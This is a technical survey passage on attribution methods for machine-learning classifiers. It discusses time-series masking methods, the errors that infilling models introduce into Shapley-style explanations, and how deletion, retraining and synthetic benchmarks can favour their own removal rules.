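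On a version of the State data, Dynamask beat FIT on both average precision (the share of highlighted readings that matter), 0.88 to 0.44, and average recall (the share of important readings that are highlighted), 0.70 to 0.60. But Crabbé and van der Schaar had changed which readings count as important. In their version, one feature counts at every time step, whereas in FIT's original test, a feature counts only when the state changes. FIT is designed to detect shifts in the prediction, so it should miss a feature that keeps the prediction steady. The better definition depends on whether the user wants to know why the risk is high or why it has just risen.

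When Leung and colleagues used the original definition, Dynamask had an AUPRC of 0.278 on State, slightly above WinIT's 0.260. However, nearly all of Dynamask's scores are close to 0 or 1, which creates many ties, so its AUPRC depends on how one interpolates between the tied points. Without interpolation, Dynamask's AUPRC fell to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.260.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, learns the replacement values as well as the mask. A regular spike in a series may be unimportant, but smoothing it away produces a series unlike any other in the data. A neural network can learn to put another spike there instead. The network reads the whole series $x$ and outputs a replacement $r(x)$, and the method minimises

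$$\|m\|_1+\|r(x)\|_1+\mathcal L\big(f(x),\,f(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures the change in the prediction. The first term penalises keeping readings, and the second pulls the replacements towards zero. Without the second term, the network could simply copy the original series and make every reading look unnecessary. In a test on State data, reducing the weight of this term from 1 to 0.1 lowered the average recall from 0.75 to 0.08.

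The network receives as input the values it is supposed to remove, and it learns replacements that preserve the model's prediction, so these replacements are not samples from a conditional distribution. A low mask value therefore means that the model's prediction can be preserved without the original reading if the model is given a helpful substitute.

On the State data, Enguehard's method had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for Dynamask and 0.42 and 0.55 for FIT. These tests also used the definition in which one feature matters at every step. On MIMIC-III, Enguehard replaced the 20% of readings ranked most important with zeros and measured the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions (higher is better). Enguehard's method scored 0.318. The best earlier method in the comparison, which did not include FIT, scored 0.128.

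But most of the improvement remained when Enguehard fixed every replacement at zero and learned only the mask, which scored 0.305. The data were standardised, so zero is the average over all patients. Replacing readings with this average can show that a patient's pressure has been low throughout, which replacing them with the patient's own average can't. The test also replaced readings with zeros, which favours a method that does the same. A network that used only past readings scored highest, at 0.344, although Enguehard had expected one that also used future readings to do better.

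*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) improved on Enguehard's method in seven of eight comparisons on the same hospital data and reports larger gains over FIT. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that, in two intensive-care patients, Dynamask's and Enguehard's scores varied less from hour to hour than other methods' scores and rose as organ failure approached. Steady scores are easier to read, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because Dynamask can include a penalty on jumps.

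### How benchmarks remove readings

Removing a reading is as hard in a test as in an explanation, because its value can still be inferred from neighbouring readings. The MIMIC-III tests of FIT therefore overwrite the flagged reading and all later readings of that feature with the last value before it. Flagging hour 10 of a 48-hour record erases 39 readings, while flagging hour 45 erases only four. A method that tends to flag early readings gets a larger drop in accuracy just because the test deletes more data.

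Leung and colleagues tried two alternative rules. One stops overwriting once the feature has moved by more than one standard deviation, and the other also fixes the total number of overwritten readings. WinIT ranked first under all three rules, which is better evidence for it than a result under any one of them. But the ranking of gradient-based and removal-based methods changed with the rule. Gradient-based methods tend to flag late readings, so the original rule puts them at a disadvantage.

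Tests that replace isolated readings may have the opposite problem and remove too little. When Enguehard replaced the top 20% of readings with each patient's own average, the model kept at least 98% of its original decisions whichever method chose the readings, which leaves little room to tell good explanations from bad ones.

More recent benchmarks still use different replacement rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two measures that differ in which readings they replace and what they replace them with. InterpretTime ignores readings with negative attribution scores and samples the new values from a specified distribution. AUC Difference ranks readings by the absolute value of their scores and copies values from an example of the opposite class. Those values can push the prediction towards the other class, so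 the result can reflect more than the loss of information. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses synthetic series with known important time points to examine why such tests can give the same method different results for different classes.

FIT and WinIT appear in few recent rankings. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) reports a small test on series with two readings, where the first influences the second. One model uses only the second reading, another uses both, and a third includes the first reading only in a term that is always zero on real data. The paper counts an explanation as correct if the first reading scores zero for the first and third models and above zero for the model that uses both.

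Kernel SHAP gave the first reading scores of 0.00, 0.42 and 0.20 for the three models, and the third score is an error caused by that model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. FIT and WinIT gave the reading 0.00 every time, so they avoided this error but missed the real effect. Dynamask barely detected it, with a score of 0.01. FIT missed the effect because it ignores delayed effects, but WinIT's window should have captured it. A test with two readings can't show how often this would happen in a 48-hour record, but it is a reason not to treat a zero from either method as proof that a model ignores a reading.

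## Errors that the infilling model adds to the explanation

An infiller determines what the classifier receives in place of a removed feature, so the resulting scores describe the two models together. Realistic fills don't solve this problem, though researchers often assume they do. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses one of Google's Gemini image tools to remove objects one at a time from driving scenes. Because the fills are photorealistic, it attributes changes in a driving model's output to the missing object rather than to rendering faults. Realism rules out grey squares and visible seams, but it doesn't ensure that the fill removes the feature. If a tool replaces a parked van with a different, equally realistic parked van, the output may stay the same however much the driving model relies on vans.

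### How large the error can be

Fix an input and a coalition $S$. Let $p(u)$ be the true probability that the removed features have the values $u$, given the known features, and let $q(u)$ be the infiller's probability. With unlimited draws, the error in the value function is

$$\hat v(S)-v(S)=\sum_u f(x_S,u)\,\big[q(u)-p(u)\big].$$

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap:

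$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_u\big|q(u)-p(u)\big|.$$

Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability the infiller adds to some fills it must take from others, and the amount it moves is exactly $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is an output of 1 for every fill that the infiller draws too often and 0 for every other fill. The error is then $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives the worst case in the other direction, so

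$$|\hat v(S)-v(S)|\le \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

If the outputs on the possible fills range from $a$ to $b$, the limit shrinks to $(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. In the example with two binary features, $x_1$ is 1 in 80% of rows with $x_2=1$, but marginal removal draws $x_1=1$ half the time. The total variation distance is therefore 0.3. The outputs range from 0.3 to 0.9, so the limit is $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, which equals the gap between the conditional value, 0.78, and the marginal value, 0.6.

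A leave-one-out score contains the whole error in the estimated value, as it does with surrogates. A Shapley value averages differences between pairs of estimated values, so its error is at most twice the largest distance for any coalition, and usually much less because the errors partly cancel. This limit does not apply to scores in log-odds, because log-odds magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1.

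The limit is uninformative for an inpainter that always returns the same fill, such as DeepFill or LaMa. If the true distribution covers countless possible images, a single image has almost no overlap with it, so the distance is close to 1. The error may still be small, depending on how the classifier responds to that image.

### When a redrawn bird is an error

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "bird" when a bird is visible and 0.1 when none is. We mask the bird, and the infiller draws a new one 60% of the time, so the average output is 0.58. As in the mammogram example, we subtract this average from the original output, which gives a score of 0.32. The output would fall by 0.8 if the bird were gone from every infilled image.

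A score of 0.32 is the correct conditional answer if birds really do appear in that spot in 60% of photographs with these surroundings. The infiller has made an error only if the true frequency is different:

| True frequency of birds in that spot | Correct conditional score | Error in the measured score of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.48 too low |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.40 too low |
| 60% | 0.32 | none |
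| 90% | 0.08 | 0.24 too high |

For an analyst who wants the 0.8, even a perfect conditional infiller is the wrong tool.

One can test whether an infiller draws birds too often by masking regions of held-out photographs, filling them, and counting the birds in the fills and in the original regions. The two counts should agree for similar surroundings. One has to choose the regions without looking at their contents, because a mask that follows a bird's outline reveals that a bird was there. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that existing inpainters often rebuild the original object from the mask's shape. Such a fill depends on pixels that were supposed to be unknown, so it is an error under any definition of removal. Wider or randomly shaped masks reduce the problem.

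*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes that even a perfect infiller adds information about the class through what it fills in. Suppose that only a bird feeder is visible and the classifier ignores feeders. The infiller has learned that feeders attract birds, so it draws one. The classifier recognises the bird, and the explanation credits the feeder, although the classifier never inferred a bird from it. Conditional removal is known to credit unused features in this way, but with images it is easy to mistake what the infiller has learned for what the classifier has learned.

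### What inpainters put in the gap

Diffusion models often replace the object they are meant to remove with another of the same kind. *CLIPAway* (Ekin, Yildirim et al., 2024) shows a person on a surfboard replaced by another person, and a plane at an airport replaced by another plane. To measure how often removal fails, Ekin and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label the area around each object before and after filling. With Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, CLIP's top label was unchanged in about 30% of cases.

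That figure probably overstates how often the model redrew the object. Ekin and colleagues report that three of the inpainters do not insert objects, yet the original label was still kept in 19% to 24% of cases with these models. The labelled area is a rectangle that can include some of the object's surroundings, which may be enough for CLIP to identify the missing object.

*RORem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training. Developers usually mask random parts of photographs and train the inpainter to restore the original content, so a model that sees half a cat learns to complete the cat. Five volunteers judged removals in 500 images and accepted 15.8% of those by a standard diffusion inpainter, 32.4% by CLIPAway and 76.2% by RORem. The volunteers also rejected blurry or unconvincing fills, so these figures don't measure redrawn objects alone either.

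For someone removing an object from a photograph, these are failures. They may not be for conditional removal, because a conditional infiller should restore content as often as it really occurs. Ekin and colleagues suggest that diffusion models insert objects because they model real images better. RORem was trained on pairs of images showing a scene with and without an object, so it is better at showing an empty scene but worse at showing what would usually be there.

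CLIPAway is less suited to attribution. It computes one summary of the background and another of the object, then subtracts the object's part from the background summary so that the inpainter avoids drawing the object again. The fill therefore depends on the removed pixels, which violates Covert and colleagues' condition for a removal rule.

An inpainter can get a better realism score by redrawing the object it was meant to remove. Ekin and colleagues tested six inpainters without their own addition, and Stable Diffusion had the best FID, a measure of realism, but the worst removal rate of the six. *ClickRemoval* (2026) points out that many studies calculate FID against the original images, which still contain the object.

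Filling the background around an object causes a different error, the stray feathers and beaks that Agarwal and Nguyen found in 50 bird photographs. When DeepFill filled only the area inside the bird's outline in the same photographs, the results looked like plausible empty scenes. Agarwal and Nguyen judged the images by eye and did not measure how the stray parts affected a classifier. This error probably makes small regions look more important than they are. If a method keeps a patch of plumage and the infiller spreads plumage across the rest of the image, the classifier may recognise the bird from the added plumage.

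### Errors outside the mask

Objects leave traces outside their own outlines, such as shadows and reflections. CLIPAway removes an object but leaves its shadow if the mask doesn't cover it, and *OSOR* (2026) notes that general inpainters are sensitive to mask quality in such cases. Both the infiller and the classifier can use the remaining shadow to identify the removed object. The infiller is right to keep the shadow, because those pixels belong to the coalition, and the mistake is in the choice of region. An analyst who wants to remove a bird and everything it causes in the image must also mask its shadow and reflection.

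Some tools alter pixels outside the region being removed. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used a Gemini image editor to remove a television from a room, and the pink glow on the wall behind it disappeared too. The edit is physically plausible, but the resulting score measures the combined effect of removing the television and the glow. Many diffusion models also compress the whole image before editing it, and Li and colleagues note that this loses detail outside the mask. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask restores that detail but can leave a visible seam.

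### Stereotyped words and overly smooth columns

A language model that gives a stereotypical word too high a probability when it fills a gap can hide a classifier's bias. Suppose a text says that a nurse finished "her" shift, and a classifier scores it 0.7 with "her" and 0.5 with "his". In the texts that the classifier handles, 80% of such sentences use "her", but the language model gives it a probability of 95%. The attribution for "her" is 0.7 minus the average score over both words. The correct average is 0.66, but the language model's probabilities give 0.69, so the attribution falls by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01. For the same sentence with "his", the attribution changes only from −0.16 to −0.19. The error therefore distorts explanations proportionally more when the sentence fits the stereotype.

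In tables, the corresponding fault is a sampler whose values vary too little. In the earlier threshold example, the model returns 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and its correct average output given $x_2=2$ is 0.25. A sampler that learns the right mean for $x_1$ but a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.6 gives 0.09. A row with $x_1$ above 2 then gets a score of 0.91 for $x_1$ instead of 0.75. The total variation distance is about 0.32, twice the actual error, because the sampler draws too few values at both extremes and only the shortage of high values affects this model's average output. A linear model would show no error because the sampler's mean is correct, so a sampler that works well for one model may fail for another.

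### When both models learned the same bias

When the classifier and the infiller learn from the same data, as they often do, an accurate infiller can hide a serious fault in the classifier. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses a benchmark called Waterbirds, made of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water.

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" with probability 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. If we remove the background from an image of a waterbird on water, an infiller trained on the same images fills in water 95% of the time. The average output is then $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$, down from 0.9, so the background scores 0.04. Removing the bird while keeping the water changes nothing, so the bird scores zero. The explanation barely shows that the classifier relies entirely on the background.

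The infiller made no error, because 0.86 is the correct conditional value for the training data. If the test images had the same bias, the coalition error would not reveal a problem either. But the classifier would fail in a zoo where ducks stand on grass. An infiller trained on images in which half the waterbirds are on land would give the background a score of 0.4, and always switching to the opposite background, as Wang and Lu do, would give 0.8. An analyst who suspects a shortcut should therefore use fills that break the suspected association, even though they are less typical of the training data.

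A bias shared by the infilling model and the classifier can also inflate a feature's score. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that standard image generators often change the clothing or background when asked to change a person's smile, eye colour or hair. If a classifier has learned the same association and responds to clothing, it will appear to respond to smiles.

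### Cues that classifiers keep using

Wang and Lu run a classifier on an image and on a matched version without a particular visual cue. At one layer at a time, they replace the network's internal values at the cue's location with those from the matched version. In early layers, this undoes most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In later layers it no longer does, because information about the cue has spread to other locations. The paper's subtitle says that image classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed, but it refers to this replacement of internal values, not to removing cues from the pixels. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that fill in missing regions of an image.

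In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working beyond some depth, typically about 60% of the way through the network. Methods that remove features inside a network should therefore do so early. The result does not show that a classifier can use something absent from its input. The "cue-free" prediction in these experiments is the classifier's output on an image without the cue, so the study assumes that removing the cue from the pixels works.

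To build those images for a dataset of dogs in various environments, the researchers needed backgrounds without dogs. They filled each gap three times, ran an object detector on the results, chose the fill with the least sign of a dog or other animal, and rejected even that one if the detector's confidence was 0.20 or more. Selecting fills this way suits their purpose, but it would bias a conditional average, which should include dogs as often as they occur.

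### Finding the infiller's share

The most direct check is to repeat the explanation with another infiller. If two infillers that aim at the same distribution give 0.58 and 0.18 for the same coalition, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two infillers trained on similar photographs can make the same errors. Agarwal and Nguyen's overall results hardly changed when they replaced DeepFill with its successor, but the two infillers are closely related.

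In a more demanding comparison, Wen and colleagues asked people and 19 vision-language models to describe 307 scenes, removed one object at a time, and measured how much the descriptions changed. The most important object was the same for models and people in 57% to 65% of scenes, and the same for two groups of people in 73%. They then remade all 1,306 edited images with an older inpainter of a different type, and the gap remained. This supports their general conclusion but not the ranking of objects in any particular scene, since individual rankings can change while the averages stay similar.

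Differences between the maps that infillers produce can be interpreted in more than one way. Chang and colleagues explained one classifier with six kinds of fill and got visibly different maps. Over 1,971 images, the maps made with DeepFill had the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the box around the object, which they interpret as a sign of fewer artifacts. It could also mean that DeepFill restored the background, or copied parts of the object into it, so that the classifier could classify the image without the real background pixels.

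Drawing many fills and reporting the spread shows how much a score depends on chance. In the bird example, the output has a standard deviation of 0.39 between fills, so an average of ten fills is typically off by 0.12. The outputs form two groups, at 0.9 and 0.1, and reporting both is more informative than reporting the average of 0.58. A narrow spread can mean that the classifier's output barely depends on what fills the gap, or that the infiller produces nearly the same fill each time.

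An analyst can separate these cases only by looking at the fills. A person or an object detector can count how many fills contain the removed object, and the analyst can compare that count with the true frequency. Wen and colleagues had two people check each image, but they asked only whether the object was gone, so an inpainter that replaced a dog with a cat could have passed. Discarding fills that contain the object changes what the score measures, from the effect of not knowing what is there to the effect of the object's absence.

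A detector trained to tell filled images from real ones gives a numerical check. With equal numbers of each, the best possible detector has an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}\big),$$

where TV is the average distance over the test images. An accuracy of 75% therefore proves that the average distance is at least 0.5. An accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the detector is a strong one. The masks must again be independent of the image's content, or the detector may learn where objects usually are.

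High detector accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the detector may be picking up faint traces of the infiller that don't affect the classifier. A better test gives the detector the classifier's internal features from a layer that all information must pass through. The error limit still holds, because the fill can affect the output only through these features.

Control edits measure how much the output changes for reasons unrelated to the removed feature. One control passes an image through the inpainter with an empty mask, which should leave the prediction unchanged. Another replaces a feature with one of the same kind, as when Wang and Lu replace a water background with a different water background. If that swap changes the output by 0.1, a score of 0.1 for the original background is little evidence that the background matters to the prediction.

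The last check replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers and repeats the explanation with the same fills. Any pattern that remains after rescaling must come from the image, the infiller or the network's architecture, because the random weights contain nothing learned in training. A map that still traces the outlines of objects may show where the image is hard to predict. A score that stays near zero, as it did for some words in Pham and colleagues' version of this test, may belong to a feature that the infiller almost always restores.

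## Testing whether infilled explanations are more accurate

An infiller can pass every check above and still produce explanations no better than those made with grey squares. Researchers therefore compare the explanations themselves, usually with the deletion test. But this test also has to remove features, and it gives better scores to explanations made with the same removal method.

### Why a test favours its own removal rule

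The bias arises in the test's first step. Removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is that feature's leave-one-out score under the test's removal rule. A leave-one-out explanation that uses the same rule and the same fills therefore always produces the largest possible first drop, however poor the rule is.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that for linear models the removal rule decides which explanation wins the whole test. Take $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1,5). If the test sets features to zero, removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 5 and removing $x_1$ lowers it by 3, so the best explanation ranks features by weight times value. If the test adds random noise to a feature instead, the size of the change depends only on the weight, and $x_1$ should come first. (The paper's proof for noise needs a small repair. Its noise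 is always positive, so with positive weights the output rises, and ranking by weight gives the largest change but not the lowest output.)

The researchers found the same instability in a ResNet-50 classifier, where the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the fill. The insertion test, which starts with everything removed and adds the top-ranked features first, gave more stable rankings. However, about 80% of its score came from images unlike any the classifier had seen, so it mostly favors maps whose top-ranked features quickly make a strange image look normal.

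The reversed rankings for text explanations and FIDO's evaluation with its own inpainter raised the same problem. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) shows roughly how large that problem is. Its modified version of RISE, a method that masks random parts of an image, improved on the original by 14% in the ordinary deletion test and by 25% in the paper's own version. With a different classifier, the gains were 7% and 16%, and in both cases the smaller figure is safer to quote.

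Some tests are circular in a simpler way. Sarpong and Commey note that if a method's scores add up to the change in output by construction, the method will always pass a test that checks whether they add up. Shapley values therefore pass this test even with a useless infiller.

A test that uses an inpainter can still be biased, because the inpainter can put back a background that the classifier relies on, as in the Waterbirds example. Picard and colleagues show a diffusion model rebuilding almost the same scene from two very different maps, so both maps would get similar deletion scores. They propose filling the gaps from an image optimised to produce zeros in the network's last hidden layer. This fill removed more information than fixed fills while keeping images closer to the training data, but it requires access to the network's internals and a new image for each model.

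### Separating the ranking from the fill

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on the removal rule. They combined five fills, four patch counts and two classifiers into 40 versions of the deletion test and ran each on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. Integrated gradients ranked above two other well-known methods when the fills were patches from random training images, but below both when a diffusion model generated the fills.

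The reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score describes a removal rule without using any explanation. It is the average probability of the original class as patches are removed in random order. Despite the name, a high score is good, because it means the classifier can still use what remains of the image. Filling the removed patches with a diffusion model scored highest. Filling them with patches from other photographs scored low because these patches, though natural, contradict the rest of the image. When a removal rule had a low score, random explanations often beat established methods, which is a clear sign that the test is unreliable.

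On a vision transformer, which can leave patches out altogether, diffusion fills scored about the same as leaving them out. This is a good argument for using diffusion as a neutral way to remove patches. But a high R-OMS score, like a low FID, does not show that the fill removed anything. It also does not show that the classifier still works in the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion tests measure only the output, which a network can produce through different internal computations.

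The R-OMS score also limits how much a test can reveal. If it is 0.3, removing important patches first can improve on random order by at most 0.3, while removing unimportant patches first can improve on it by up to 0.7. Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=(\text{least first}-\text{random})+(\text{random}-\text{most first})=\text{least first}-\text{most first}.$$

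Each term is the average class probability for that order of removal. The random term cancels. The resulting measure, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), produced only 7 different rankings across the 40 versions, and these differed mainly among the lower-ranked methods. SRG requires one extra deletion curve and works with fills that take little compute.

SRG still depends partly on the fill, because both remaining terms use it. When Picard and colleagues tried SRG with 12 attribution methods and ten fixed fills, the rankings changed again. They attribute the difference to fills that remove more information than those in the original study.

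Blücher and colleagues also measured how much it helps an explanation to use the same removal rule as the test. In a test that filled patches from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values made with the same fill had an SRG of 0.47. Those made with the worst-performing fill had 0.40, so matching the test's fill added at most 0.07. Even the lower score beat the best competing method, which had 0.35. The comparison left out Shapley values made with diffusion fills, which were too slow to compute, so it doesn't show whether better infilling improves Shapley values.

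### Tests that refill with a diffusion model

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, ask whether changing the highlighted region can turn the prediction into one particular alternative, the classifier's second choice. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the highest-scoring 10%.
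2. Have Stable Diffusion fill them, with the name of the second-choice class as the prompt.
3. Run the classifier. If it does not now predict that class, the score is zero.
4. If it does, explain the new prediction with the same attribution method. The score is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie in the filled area or already supported the second choice.
5. Repeat with larger areas, up to 50% of the image.

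The limit exists because Stable Diffusion often just adds another object of the requested class when it has more than half the image to fill. The test also needs classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, so Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images from each class name and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG and 704 for a vision transformer. The test excludes images whose second-choice class was removed, and the removed classes tend to be the fine-grained ones where people most need an explanation.

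The researchers judged the test by how far it separates real attribution methods from random maps, after rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1. The average distance was 0.49 for ResNet-50 and 0.55 for VGG. Blurring, the best of the three ordinary fills, gave 0.43 and 0.42. For the vision transformer, blurring did about as well.

Random maps are a weak baseline here, because it is hard to draw a recognisable animal in scattered patches, whatever the classifier relies on. A fixed square in the middle of every image would be a stricter baseline. This bias against scattered maps may also explain why SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, came first with ordinary fills but not in this test. Cohen and colleagues attribute the change to the unnatural images that ordinary fills create, and both explanations could be true. Step 4 also reintroduces some circularity, because the attribution method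 being tested contributes to its own score.

In a user study, 22 people mostly preferred the maps that the new test ranked highest, though agreement with people is weak evidence of fidelity.

In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on microscope images of normal lymph node tissue. They used it to replace the regions that seven attribution methods had highlighted in 100 tumour samples, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and tracked the predicted probability of a tumour. Like the healthy fills described earlier, this measures how the prediction changes when the tumour is absent.

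They compared the resulting ranking with a reference ranking based on how well each map overlapped with the annotated tumours. Five of the seven methods (71%) had the same position in both, compared with three of seven for the best older fills. But five of the methods had almost the same overlap, between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order in the reference could easily be chance. The best and worst methods were the same under all six fills. Overlap is also a poor measure of fidelity to the classifier, as with the CT scans of kidney tumours.

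### Retraining and GOAR

ROAR, the retraining test, avoids unfamiliar inputs but can leak information through the position of the gaps. Suppose an explanation removes the top left corner of every cat picture and the bottom right corner of every dog picture. The retrained model can tell cats from dogs by the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high whatever the test removed. ROAD, proposed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, makes the gaps harder to detect by filling them with noisy interpolation from nearby pixels. It needs no retraining but works only for images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead, and checks for leaks by also deleting the same amount of content at random.

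Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, show that ROAR and ROAD can also fail to distinguish a correct attribution from a noisy one. In their planted-feature test, each example has 64 features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. Any single feature is enough to identify the class about 97% of the time, so accuracy barely falls until almost all of them are removed. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the correct attribution, ROAR and ROAD gave every version the same result.

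GOAR does not delete features. It treats the attribution as a direction and moves the whole input the opposite way:

$$\tilde x=x-\alpha\,a,$$

where $a$ is the list of scores and $\alpha$ sets the distance. The result usually lies off the data manifold, and a retrained model could recognise the class from the pattern that GOAR subtracted. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and has a diffusion model remove it again, which brings the input back towards realistic data. It then retrains the classifier and counts how many examples it has misclassified at any distance so far. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than random scores.

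In the planted-feature test, GOAR ranked the versions correctly by how much noise they contained. Park and colleagues also used three tabular datasets in which an interpretable model, such as logistic regression, provides the correct attribution. GOAR's results had the highest correlation with the correct answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. On a census dataset, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with how well an explanation identified the top features, compared with −0.75 for ROAR.

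These references suit GOAR, however, because the correct attribution for a logistic regression is its list of coefficients, which is a direction. Simple gradients are also directions, and they consistently did best in GOAR. A Shapley value is a share of the output, so subtracting it from a pixel or an income has no clear meaning. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank them. GOAR is therefore a poor choice for comparing infilled Shapley values with other kinds. The diffusion step is quick for small images, taking three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10, but retraining takes additional time.

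### When the choice of features reveals the class

Most attribution methods explain one class at a time and give low scores to features that count against it. Showing only the top-ranked features can make the class look more likely than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage and gives the example of a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

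In one constructed example, $x_1$ is 1 for 80% of inputs and $x_2$ is independently 1 for 50%. The predicted class has a probability of 1 for the input (1,0) and 0.5 for all others. The explanation shows only $x_1$ when $x_1$ is 1, and only $x_2$ otherwise.

| Input | Probability given both features | Feature shown | Probability given that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.5 | $x_1=1$ | 0.75 |
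| (1,0) | 1.0 | $x_1=1$ | 0.75 |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | $x_2=1$ | 0.5 |
| (0,0) | 0.5 | $x_2=0$ | 0.9 |

For (0,0), the explanation omits the one fact that rules out a confident prediction, so the probability appears to be 0.9 instead of 0.5. This error comes from the choice of features, and even a perfect infiller cannot prevent it, because the conditional probabilities in the table are already exact.

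The leak is worse when the explanation uses the true label. A few features can then predict the label better than the complete input does, because their selection depends on the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that this cannot happen on average if the explanation depends only on the input, as explanations of the predicted class do. Such explanations can still mislead about individual inputs, as in the table.

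To test for leakage, researchers use a surrogate like EVAL-X, which is trained on random masks so that it cannot learn to infer the label from a mask's shape. They give it the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on of each input's features, ranked by attribution, and plot the log probability of the true label. A curve that rises above the value for the complete input suggests leakage or errors in the surrogate.

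On complete inputs, the original models and their surrogates had AUROCs (the same measure as the AUC above) of 0.997 and 0.997 for heart recordings, 0.947 and 0.951 for retinal photographs, and 0.775 and 0.774 for hospital discharge notes. These scores rule out a generally bad surrogate but are weak evidence about partial inputs, which the test uses. Explanations that cannot leak on average are a better check. They rose only slightly above the line, while many that used the true label rose further, so surrogate error is unlikely to be the main cause.

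The same experiment compared two versions of SHAP, one that replaced removed features with zeros or a mask token and one that used a surrogate. For explanations of the predicted class, the areas under the curve (higher is better) were −0.097 and −0.095 respectively for heart recordings, −1.598 and −1.623 for retinal photographs, and −0.615 and −0.614 for discharge notes. The 95% intervals overlap in all three cases. Using a surrogate therefore made no clear difference, even though the test also used a surrogate, which should have favoured that version.

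### Tests with a known answer

Synthetic data avoid the circularity because the researcher knows which features matter without needing a removal rule. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated images of birds, so researchers can render the same picture without a beak or a wing and don't need an inpainter to fill in what was behind it. But the images are less realistic, and a method that works on cartoon birds may fail on photographs.

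Even when a test has a known correct answer, that answer depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. In the earlier example of a model that ignores $x_2$, a test that counts any credit for $x_2$ as a mistake marks even a perfect conditional method as wrong. Frye and colleagues' outlier task, by contrast, favours conditional removal. FunnyBirds measures something different from both, namely what happens when a part is absent.

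A fair test is to compute the correct $v(S)$ under the removal rule the method claims to follow, then measure how far the method's estimate is from it. Independent features are a useful starting point because marginal and conditional removal then give the same $v(S)$, so a method that gets it wrong is wrong under both rules.

### A minimum set of tests

A paper that proposes a new infilling method should include at least these tests:

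1. Say whether the explanation should describe the model, the data or the effect of a feature's absence. Then compare it with exact values on synthetic data, first with independent features and then with increasingly correlated ones.
2. Keep the attribution method fixed and change only the fill, with the same number of model runs and several random seeds. Otherwise, a gain may come from something else, as with FIDO. Include random scores and, for images, a fixed square in the middle.
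3. Run the deletion test in both orders with at least three removal rules, including a simple fill and an infiller unrelated to the one in the explanation. Report each result separately, along with the curve for random order. Only a gain under rules that the explanation did not use is good evidence.
4. Explain the predicted class, never the true label, and check the top-ranked features for leakage with a surrogate trained on random masks.
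5. Add a retraining test if the explanation should describe the data. It is the wrong test for an explanation of one particular model, because a retrained model can switch to features that the original ignored.
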